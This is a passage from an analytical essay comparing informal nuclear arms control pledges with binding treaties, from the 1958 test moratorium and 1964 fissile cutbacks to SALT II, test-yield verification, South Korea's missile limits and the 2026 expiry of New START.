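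Khrushchev's explanation was probably not the whole truth, because the logistics for the tests began in the spring, well before the Berlin crisis peaked that August, though governments also prepare for things they have not decided to do. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* calls the moratorium fragile from the beginning, with weapons establishments pushing hard to resume while political tension rose, which seems right. The moratorium lasted 34 months with no signed text, longer than a sceptic would have predicted, but it ended when one government decided that it needed the tests more than it needed the other side's restraint.

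### The fissile material cutbacks of 1964

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. From the late 1950s the United States proposed that both superpowers stop making it for weapons, under inspection, but Moscow refused. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) uses declassified documents to show that the United States was far ahead after a huge expansion of its plants during the 1950s, and that the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze until it had caught up. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why Washington expected his government to agree when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. Eisenhower also hoped inspection would give Washington "broad access all through the Soviet Union", which is unlikely to have reassured Tsarapkin.

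Soon after taking office, President Johnson ordered a 25 per cent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, hoping that others would follow. These cuts required neither inspection nor a negotiated text. In March 1964 he proposed to Khrushchev that they announce further cuts together. Khrushchev took so long to answer that American officials became worried, and the two leaders' messages eventually crossed on 17 April.

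Three days later Johnson said at an Associated Press lunch in New York that he had ordered another cut in enriched uranium production, to be made over four years. With the earlier cuts, this would lower plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow released its own statement the same day.

The Soviet promise was much vaguer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev said that his country would stop building two large new plutonium reactors and make less uranium-235, which is used in weapons. He gave no figure for the uranium cut because, he said, the amount depended on what all the NATO countries produced, and he knew nothing of French plans. He called the step useful but "not a disarmament measure", and proposed using the same method of mutual example to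 withdraw troops from Germany.

Britain had even less to offer. Its prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, had told Khrushchev only in general terms that he would associate himself with the American statement. The next day he told the House of Commons that British production had always been on a much smaller scale, and welcomed the news that the other two governments were reducing their "planned production" (Hansard, 1964). A cut in planned production is almost impossible for outsiders to check, since a government can make more every year and still truthfully say that it has made less than it once intended.

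Johnson was not giving up much, and a few days later he described the materials as "unneeded", in remarks published by the American Presidency Project. His advisers reported on 22 April that Congress and most foreign governments had reacted well, though the French found the step unsatisfactory and the Chinese said that the Americans had deceived the Soviet Union.

American intelligence had little chance of checking Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union had put three of the plutonium reactors in tunnels near Krasnoyarsk so they would survive an American nuclear attack. Some of the new enrichment plants used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. An American report had warned in 1960 that such plants would be easier to hide than the older kind, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers.

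Russian publications and memoirs have since revealed a good deal about both programmes. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, used them to reconstruct the operating history of the Soviet production reactors. ADE-5 in Siberia, the last large graphite reactor the Soviet Union built for plutonium, started up after the announcement, in June 1966 according to Diakov's table and in 1965 according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was therefore presumably not one of the two reactors that Khrushchev gave up, and the fact that no more followed it fits his promise.

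ADE-5 and its sister reactors each made about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the two abandoned reactors were of the same type, they would have added a tonne to annual Soviet output, which Diakov puts at about 4.5 tonnes. Abandoning them would have cut planned output by about 18 per cent, close to Johnson's 20 per cent cut in plutonium. Khrushchev may have given up reactors he did not need, as Johnson did.

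Existing reactors became more productive in the meantime. Three at the Mayak complex in the Urals ran at about 600 megawatts in 1963 and later at 1,200. Mayak's oldest reactor had averaged about 600 megawatts before a refit. It came back into use in April 1964, the month of the announcements, and averaged 900 megawatts from 1965. The promise not to build two reactors did not limit the output of the others, just as the limit on Backfires allowed improvements to the bomber. Plutonium output stopped growing in about 1966 but stayed at 4.5 tonnes a year until 1990.

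The Soviet record on uranium looks worse. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates the capacity of the four Soviet enrichment plants in separative work units, the standard measure of how much enriching a plant can do. Centrifuges began operating at one plant in June 1964, two months after Khrushchev's promise. At another, a new centrifuge facility opened in stages between 1964 and 1966 and could do about 720,000 units a year. By Podvig's figures for weapons material, that capacity would produce about 3.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for some 170 warheads at 20 kilograms each.

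Podvig's estimates add up to a capacity of about 4.4 million units a year at three of the four plants by 1963, when the fourth had only just opened. By 1971 all four had a total of about 13 million, so capacity had grown to between two and a half and three times its 1963 level.

Enrichment plants also supply fuel for submarines and power stations, so their capacity doesn't directly measure weapons production. But nearly all the power reactors in Podvig's tally started up in 1972 or later, and the Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe only in the 1970s. Unless the new machines stood idle or were used to stockpile reactor fuel, much of the extra enrichment in the late 1960s probably went into weapons. By the time production ended in 1988, the Soviet Union had made about 1,250 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, almost twice the American amount.

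This still does not prove that Moscow broke its word. Khrushchev had named no quantity or starting level for uranium, and he fell from power six months later. His promise on plutonium was definite, and the Soviet Union seems to have kept it.

### The presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991–92

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges. The superpowers had made many thousands of them, and no treaty limited their number or use. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. He asked the Soviet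 Union to do the same but did not make the American withdrawal conditional on its answer.

Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also take tactical weapons off its ships and multi-purpose submarines, and move air-defence warheads into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated these promises for Russia and added that it would destroy a third of its naval tactical warheads, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its tactical bombs and missiles for aircraft.

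The American cuts covered about 1,300 artillery shells, 850 missile warheads and 500 naval weapons. NATO also decided to halve the number of American bombs in Europe, which Bush's announcement had not included. About 100 tactical bombs are still at European bases, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

The Russian cuts were probably larger, but nobody outside Russia can say by how much. Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin stated how many weapons his country had, and outside estimates for 1991 ranged from under 15,000 to over 20,000. Recent American estimates put the current arsenal at between 1,000 and 2,000. Many of the warheads were approaching the end of their service lives, so Russia would have retired some without any pledge.

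The initiatives provided for no inspections and no exchange of figures. Satellite photographs of a storage site cannot show how many warheads are inside, or whether a government has destroyed a warhead or only stored it. A navy can return a stored weapon to its ship much faster than a factory could build a new one, so a government can fully keep a pledge on deployment and still retain most of the military capability.

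Both governments had strong reasons of their own to act. The American army had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe. Moscow had weapons scattered across republics that were about to become independent, and by May 1992 it had brought the tactical ones back to Russia. These were the kind of parallel steps Adelman had recommended in 1984, and they came much faster than a treaty could have; the START negotiations had taken nine years.

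American officials came to doubt that the Russian army had given up all its nuclear warheads for tactical missiles, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments Russia was violating. Russian officials maintained that they had kept their pledges. Without an agreed baseline or inspections, neither government could show the other to be wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a sharp deterioration in Russia's compliance with its older arms control commitments in general.

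The American pledges are now in question too. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, a Senate committee's draft of this year's main defence policy bill recommends authorising new air-launched and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, and a Pentagon strategy review also emphasises tactical weapons. A new ground-launched weapon would reverse Bush's 1991 pledge.

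### South Korea's missile guidelines, 1979–2021

South Korea promised to limit a capability, as the Soviet Union did with the Backfire's range, but its promise included specific figures. Neither Seoul nor Washington has published the 1979 guidelines, which by all accounts limited South Korean ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. In return, Seoul received American missile technology. Kim (2021) explains in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* that Washington wanted to frustrate South Korea's ambition to build nuclear weapons. Such weapons are less useful to a country without a suitable missile to deliver them.

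The two governments relaxed the limits four times and then abolished them.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joins an international missile export regime |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | |
| 2017 | 800 km | none | |
| 2020 | 800 km | none | Limits on solid-fuel space rockets end |
| 2021 | none | none | The guidelines end |

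The Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* dates the first revision of South Korea's missile guidelines to 2001. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea ending range and warhead limits* (2021) gives 1997, but the United States and South Korea were still negotiating the revision in 1999.

The guidelines limited payload as well as range because a rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead. The Hyunmoo-4, which South Korea began testing in 2020, has an official range of 800 kilometres, apparently with a warhead of about 2,000 kilograms. With half that weight it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020). So when the allies dropped the payload limit in 2017, they also weakened the range limit, which stayed at 800 kilometres. The ballast in the Soviet SS-20 had posed the same problem.

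The United States could partly observe South Korea's missile work. In 1999 *The New York Times* reported that American satellites had photographed a rocket-motor test station, which Pentagon analysts believed South Korea had built to develop longer-range missiles in secret. According to SpaceWar's summary of the report, South Korea had also made a short test flight that April of a missile that appeared to break the agreement. The missile was supposed to fly up to 500 kilometres, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clandestine South Korea Missile Development Programme Reported* (1999). Seoul denied hiding anything and said it had kept Washington fully informed, AFP (1999) reported.

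This accusation is hard to judge from outside, because a short flight does not demonstrate a long range and the limit itself was unclear at the time. Disarmament Diplomacy gave it as 300 kilometres, while some South Korean officials told reporters that Washington had already agreed to that figure in place of 180. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists an earlier South Korean missile, copied from an American design, with a range of 260 kilometres and a payload of 450 kilograms. That payload is only a tenth below the limit, which would hardly explain a range 80 kilometres over the original 180-kilometre cap. If the listing is right, South Korea had either exceeded that cap or had permission to exceed it.

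Washington kept negotiating after the first public sign of a breach. Robert Einhorn, who led the American delegation, said it was "sympathetic" to Seoul's wish for longer-ranged missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. South Korea wanted a range limit of 300 kilometres for missiles it deployed and 500 for research. The United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 after 20 rounds of talks in just over five years, according to The Independent's *South Korea to deploy new strike missiles*.

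South Korea's dependence on the United States is an obvious explanation for why it accepted such limits for 42 years. It needed American technology at first, and American troops and the alliance throughout. In repeated-game terms, it had far more to lose from a quarrel than to gain from a few hundred kilometres of range. This may explain why Seoul spent years asking for permission instead of building what it wanted and announcing it afterwards. In later talks it sought 1,000 kilometres and settled for 800. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the guidelines were the main obstacle in 2020 to South Korea officially unveiling and deploying a longer-range missile it already had the technology to build.

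South Korea's dependence allowed the United States to enforce the cap, but North Korea's actions gave Washington more and more reason to want a well-armed ally. The first increase in the cap followed North Korea's firing of a missile over Japan in 1998. The 2012 revision followed the sinking of a South Korean warship and the shelling of an island in 2010, and the payload limit ended after North Korea's nuclear test of September 2017. By 2021 the cap no longer served either government, and the South Korean prime minister celebrated "complete missile sovereignty".

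South Korea's growing industry probably weakened American leverage too, since a country that can build its own rockets has less need of someone else's. The cap also never covered every weapon that could hit North Korea. It applied to ballistic missiles, and South Korea deployed cruise missiles that could potentially fly 1,500 kilometres, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Cruise missiles are slower and carry less, but someone worried about nuclear delivery would not obviously exclude them.

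The cap delayed South Korea's longer-range ballistic missiles, probably by years. South Korea also never built a nuclear weapon, which was Washington's main concern. The missile limits may have helped prevent this, though Seoul had ended its bomb programme in the mid-1970s, before it accepted them.

### Features that went with success

| Pledge | What it limited | What the other side could see | What happened |
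|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Activity | Most explosions, but little of the preparation | Held for 34 months, then collapsed |
| Fissile material cutbacks, 1964 | Production | Very little on the Soviet side | No more large Soviet plutonium reactors after ADE-5, but enrichment capacity grew |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | Deployment | Little, with no agreed starting figures | Very large withdrawals, then disputes over what Russia kept |
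| South Korean guidelines, 1979–2021 | Capability | Test sites and flights | Slowed ballistic missiles, with repeated relaxation |

In these four cases, the motives of the government making the promise mattered more than how easily others could monitor compliance. The moratorium was the easiest to monitor but ended most abruptly, while the initiatives of 1991–92 removed thousands of weapons even though they were nearly impossible to check. Bush, Gorbachev and Johnson promised things they already had reasons to do. South Korea accepted a limit it disliked in exchange for technology and protection. The moratorium required two rivals to give up something that both their weapons establishments badly wanted, and each received only the other's restraint in return.

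Definite promises also worked better than vague ones. Khrushchev apparently kept his promise about two reactors, but his promise about uranium was so vague that nobody can say what keeping it would have meant. Definite promises still left gaps, which governments used by designing weapons while they were not testing, running old reactors harder, putting warheads into storage and building cruise missiles. An assessment of such a pledge therefore has to cover the related activities it still allows as well as the limit itself.

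Four cases are too few to show how often informal pledges succeed, and these were chosen because they limit different things and left good records. Promises that governments quietly kept or forgot are less likely to leave such records. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature: South Korea was an ally, the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, and the moratorium ran into a crisis over Berlin.

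## The same limits with and without legal force

To see how much legal form matters, it helps to follow a single limit whose legal status changed while its content stayed roughly the same, because separate pledges differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show it. SALT II never became binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect it. They signed a cap on underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it didn't come into force until 1990. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was binding until it expired in February 2026.

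### SALT II as an unratified limit

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Under international law, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Reagan administration did so in 1981, and from then on neither side had even this weak legal duty.

The following year Reagan decided that the United States would not undercut SALT II, or the expired SALT I agreement on missiles, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He thought SALT I unfair and SALT II seriously flawed, but the White House later explained that he adopted the policy to create a better atmosphere for the upcoming START negotiations.

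The policy led the United States to give up weapons. In 1985 a new Trident submarine was about to take American forces over the treaty's limit on missiles with multiple warheads, so Reagan had an older submarine dismantled to stay within it. He did this even though he disliked the treaty and was not legally required to follow it.

But the informal version was weaker than the treaty. SALT II would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had 2,504 when it signed, so it would have had to scrap 254. Because the treaty was never ratified, those cuts never became mandatory. American officials interpreted the Soviet commitment as a freeze at 2,504.

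### The charges of 1985 and the end of restraint

In December 1985 the White House charged the Soviet Union with exceeding even that number. The directive gives no figure for the excess. It lists the charge alongside the findings on the Backfire and several charges about the SS-25, a new mobile missile.

SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union had used its allowance on the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the old SS-13. Under the treaty, a modified missile counted as a new type if certain measurements differed from the original's by more than 5 per cent. One was throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can send toward its target. After studying nearly three years of Soviet test flights, the Americans concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight made it a new type.

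The Americans also argued that the SS-25 violated the treaty even if Moscow was right that it was only an improved SS-13. The treaty banned tests of an existing missile with a single warhead that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight, because a missile with that much spare capacity could later carry more warheads. American measurements put the SS-25's warhead below that limit, which, if correct, meant the Soviet Union was in breach whether or not the missile was new. Moscow encrypted much of the radio data from the flights, which made the measurements harder and, in Washington's view, was a further breach.

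The White House described these as violations of a "political commitment" and the radar near Krasnoyarsk as a violation of "legal obligations". But it also said that all deliberate violations were, in a fundamental sense, equally important. It conceded that some had little military significance and worried that they would become precedents if nobody objected.

In June 1985 Reagan gave the Soviet Union extra time to correct its conduct and said he would watch its compliance, military build-up and seriousness in the arms talks. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. In a report to Congress the following March, the White House gave the pattern of Soviet non-compliance as the main reason. It also reported that Backfire production had evidently run slightly above thirty a year until 1984, which agrees with the CIA's count.

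SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 if it had come into force. The informal commitment to its limits lasted several months longer. The United States stayed within the limits until 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles and so exceeded the combined ceiling on such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

In the meantime, the United States had offered a substitute. At a special meeting in July, American officials said that, if the threat did not change significantly, their country would deploy no more launchers and bombers, and no more warheads on ballistic missiles, than the Soviet Union did. They also invited the Soviet Union to join a framework of mutual restraint, but it responded negatively.

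The charges came from an administration that had never wanted the treaty, and the Soviet Union denied them. Despite the quarrel, the ceiling on Soviet launchers and bombers was probably not limiting their numbers very much by 1986. When the two governments exchanged figures for START in 1990, after four years without even a political commitment, the Soviet total was 2,500, four below its 1979 level. Perhaps the Soviet Union had no use for more launchers and bombers, since it could add warheads to the ones it had, or perhaps it still hoped for a treaty.

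### A cap on the size of nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This limited capability, since a state that cannot test a larger warhead will have trouble developing one it trusts. The Senate had not approved the treaty by the end of March 1976, when the limit was due to take effect, but both governments said they would observe the limit anyway.

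Neither side could visit the other's tests, so American analysts estimated Soviet yields from earthquake recorders thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, and seismologists calculate its magnitude from the size of the waves that arrive, with a correction for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so one more unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula of this kind:

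magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The number b is usually about 0.75 to 0.8, while a depends on the rock around the explosion and on what lies beneath it. Analysts can find both only from explosions of known yield, and most of the yields the Americans knew were from their own tests in Nevada.

Nevada was a misleading guide because the upper mantle beneath it is hot and absorbs much of the energy in the waves that seismologists use. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that lets more of the energy through, so the same bomb looks larger there than in Nevada.

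Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, using the formula magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons). Later work put a at about 3.92 and b at 0.81 for hard rock in Nevada, and at 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With those values, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and wrongly report that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit threefold.

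American agencies knew about this bias and corrected for it, but they disagreed about how much to subtract. With b at 0.75, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent. Some academic seismologists, among them Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, used another kind of wave, which travels near the surface and largely avoids the mantle. They concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

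Even with the bias removed, individual estimates would scatter. In the 1980s the usual figure for the uncertainty was a factor of two, meaning a 95 per cent chance that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one test in five will appear to exceed 200 kilotons. Over ten such tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will. A country that complies but tests right up to the limit will therefore seem to break it fairly regularly.

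The negotiators had anticipated part of this. They recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though the two sides would consult about them. The Backfire statement made no such allowance for exceeding its limit of 30 bombers a year.

In the December 1985 directive, the White House admitted "verification uncertainties" but reaffirmed its finding that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Elsewhere the directive was more cautious, describing what Moscow would have gained "if" the yields had been substantially above the limit. The finding referred to "legal obligations" although neither government had ratified the treaty, presumably because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Early the next year the CIA changed how it estimated Soviet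 yields, which reportedly lowered its estimates by about a fifth. The public accusation remained and was part of the record of non-compliance that the administration put before Congress.

### The experiment of 1988

The 1974 agreement partly addressed the bias. It required each side to give the other the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions at each site, so that the other could correct its formula. But this exchange was to take place when the two governments exchanged documents of ratification. The Reagan administration would not ratify until verification improved, so the two sides did not share the data that would have improved it.

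Reagan wanted to measure yields at the test site, with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from this rate without assuming anything about the mantle.

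The superpowers agreed to try this on one explosion each, with a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. American and Soviet teams measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Foreign instruments so close to a warhead posed the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because electrical signals from the first instant of the explosion could have revealed something about the warhead's design. The engineers therefore added equipment to keep that information out of the recordings.

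The measurements at Semipalatinsk gave American seismologists a recent Soviet explosion of known yield, which they had lacked. Its magnitude was about 6.0. The Nevada formula converts that to about 370 kilotons, more than twice the top of the agreed range, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 117. The experiment confirmed that the bias was large and roughly what the academic seismologists had been saying.

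In the same year Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the whole record and found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance. It also thought calibration could reduce the uncertainty of seismic estimates from a factor of two to a factor of about 1.3. In the earlier example, the proportion of 150-kiloton tests that appear larger than 200 kilotons would then fall from one in five to about one in sixty. Better information of this kind reduces false alarms and makes real breaches easier to recognise.

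One experiment could not rule out every past breach, and the Soviet Union had chosen which explosion to show. But its engineers could hardly have chosen the geology, which had caused most of the trouble.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol, which allowed each to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons and to inspect those above 35. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so all its restraint under the 150-kiloton limit, over more than fourteen years, came before the treaty was in force. The United States went on testing until September 1992, so the legal obligation and the inspections applied to some American tests.

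American analysts never had an equivalent of the Semipalatinsk explosion for the Backfire. If they had watched one aircraft fly a known distance on a known amount of fuel, they could have corrected their assumptions about its engines, which would have settled most of the dispute over its range. They would still have had to agree on what range made it an intercontinental bomber. The test ban didn't have this problem because its limit was set at 150 kilotons from the start.

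### New START and its inspectors

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The two governments also exchanged data, showed each other new types of weapon and met in a joint commission at least twice a year.

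Inspections mattered most for the limit on warheads. Satellite photographs can show missile silos and submarines but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. An inspector at the base could choose a missile, have its front section opened and count the objects inside, though the host was allowed to cover them.

The treaty lost its inspections, its data exchange and its legal force at different times.

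| Period | Legal status | Inspections | Exchange of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to early 2020 | In force | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 to February 2023 | In force | No | Yes |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | In force, but Russia had suspended its participation | No | No, from soon after the suspension |
| Since 5 February 2026 | Expired | No | No |

The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty. According to WSOC-TV, he argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin stressed that it was not withdrawing and promised to keep to the numerical limits. The following month a Russian diplomat announced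 that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces with the United States (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Washington then withheld its own data.

The United States called the suspension irresponsible and unlawful, and found Russia in breach for refusing inspections, commission meetings and data, according to *Τραμπ* (2026), from the Greek outlet Dnews. Inspections did not resume after the finding, and for New START's last three years each side had to check the limits mainly with its own intelligence. Russia's promise to respect the caps was more like Brezhnev's promises than like the 2010 treaty, except that the treaty's text still defined what the numbers meant.

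### After the treaty expired

The treaty permitted one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so any further restraint had to be voluntary. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, so that the two could negotiate a successor. Donald Trump did not commit. Just before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said it assumed that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" connected with it.

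What happened next is uncertain. Negotiators had been meeting in Abu Dhabi, and on 5 February the news site Axios reported that they were close to an arrangement to keep observing the treaty, possibly for six months. It was unclear whether the arrangement would be formally written down (Kalia, Shalal and Landay, 2026, *US and Russia finalising deal to extend New START nuclear arms treaty*). According to UNN's *US and Russia to adhere to New START treaty*, one of Axios's reporters, citing a single source, said that both sides would keep to the limits for at least six months while they negotiated.

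The same day, Trump called New START a "badly negotiated deal" and proposed that experts work on a modernised treaty instead (Geo News, *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh nuclear framework*, 2026). His spokeswoman denied that there was any temporary agreement to follow the old terms, according to *Trump Signals Possible New START Extension* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet that drew on agency copy. If Axios's sources were right, negotiators had reached an understanding that the White House would not acknowledge. But they may only have discussed one.

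On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia's moratorium remained in place, but "only as long as the United States doesn't exceed the said limits". Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports the remark and adds that some analysts thought Russia wanted to avoid the expense of an arms race while paying for the war in Ukraine. A week earlier the foreign ministry had said that Russia was free to choose its next steps. The two statements are compatible, because a state with no obligation to keep the limits can still announce that it will.

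Lavrov's pledge, like Reagan's 1982 policy, made one side's restraint depend on the other's. In the 1980s, however, Moscow and Washington had a working commission, created under an earlier treaty, where they could argue about whether the condition had been met. In 2026, New START's commission had not met for years, and the treaty had expired.

### Numbers without definitions

The condition in Lavrov's pledge is hard to apply. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss what they call a handshake deal. Lewis points out that it would keep the treaty's central numerical limits without the definitions or the verification. Each government could then decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon.

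The American arsenal shows why a warhead limit needs agreed counting rules. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026, according to Mail.ru's *США раскрыли данные о своем ядерном арсенале*. That is above the 1,550 limit, but it includes about 100 short-range bombs in Europe, which New START did not cover, and 300 weapons stored at bomber bases. The treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The remaining 1,370 warheads were on missiles, and adding one for each of the 65 or so nuclear-capable bombers brings the total to about 1,435, which is within the limit. A Russian official who wanted to declare the condition broken could cite the higher figure, and without the treaty's counting rules an American official could only reply that he was counting differently.

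Both countries can also add warheads quickly. Each American land-based missile carried one warhead in February but can carry more. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that the Air Force said it was ready, if the government asked, to add warheads to the missiles and to restore nuclear weapons to the 30 B-52 bombers then limited to conventional ones. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its fourteen Trident submarines, or 56 tubes in total.

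Warheads on submarines would be harder for Russia to track. A Trident missile can carry up to eight warheads, so fourteen submarines with twenty missiles each could hold 2,240. The estimate for February was about 970. The margin is smaller than those figures suggest, because some submarines are always under repair and the reserve warheads may not all be ready. Even so, the Navy could go well past the old limit without changing anything visible from space. Lewis expected submarines to return to sea with more warheads aboard and thought the Russians would not know.

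Within days of the treaty's expiry, the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). This may not have broken Lavrov's condition, since the United States had room under the ceilings, but it shows that Washington was not treating the old arrangements as binding in practice.

If there was a six-month understanding, it ran out in early August and nothing replaced it. Russia had proposed keeping the main limits and the United States had declined to discuss it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that on 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that nobody had taken up the Russian proposal.

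Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

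The two countries still carry out several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The same article considers a voluntary commitment by the United States, Russia and China to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this because it is unlikely to reach that number even with every launcher loaded, but the article warns that the commitment could become unstable without formal verification. Missiles and bombers are easier to count than warheads, so the lack of inspectors would weaken a limit on them less. But such a limit would also restrain each country less, because it could add warheads to the missiles it kept.

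Newspapers described February 2026 as the first time in more than half a century without caps on the two arsenals. Lewis concedes that this depends on how one counts. The SALT I limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and SALT II never came into force, so there was no binding limit on either country's long-range offensive weapons until START took effect in 1994, though the ban on nationwide missile defences remained in force throughout. For most of those seventeen years, Washington and Moscow relied on political commitments, their satellites and the expectation of another treaty. In late 2026 they still had the satellites, but much less political commitment and much less expectation of another treaty.

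### Treaties with no oversight

Like New START in its last years, many arms control agreements have combined a legal obligation with little verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the kind of oversight they provide. Under the strongest kind, an independent body with rights of access can confirm what states claim. Under weaker agreements, states only report on themselves, and under the next weakest, a party can only raise concerns. The largest group, about fifty agreements or nearly 40 per cent, provides no oversight.

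By their count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. They conclude that verification needs a political moment when rivals are highly vulnerable to each other and have some mutual trust.

The study came out of a two-day research workshop in Uppsala in April 2026, and its categories are rough. It counts every agreement once, however important. It also leaves out a state's own intelligence, so satellites may be able to check an agreement with "no oversight" quite well. American and Soviet inspectors worked for their own governments, so it is odd to class START under independent verification. These details probably do not affect the main finding, which is that states have often accepted binding limits on weapons without giving anyone the right to check them. Wan and colleagues call this a political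 choice. In some cases it may have been sensible, if a breach would have been obvious or nobody had much reason to cheat.

A comparison based only on legal form would therefore put New START in 2012 and New START in 2024 in the same category, although American officials knew much less about Russian warheads in 2024.

### What ratification changed

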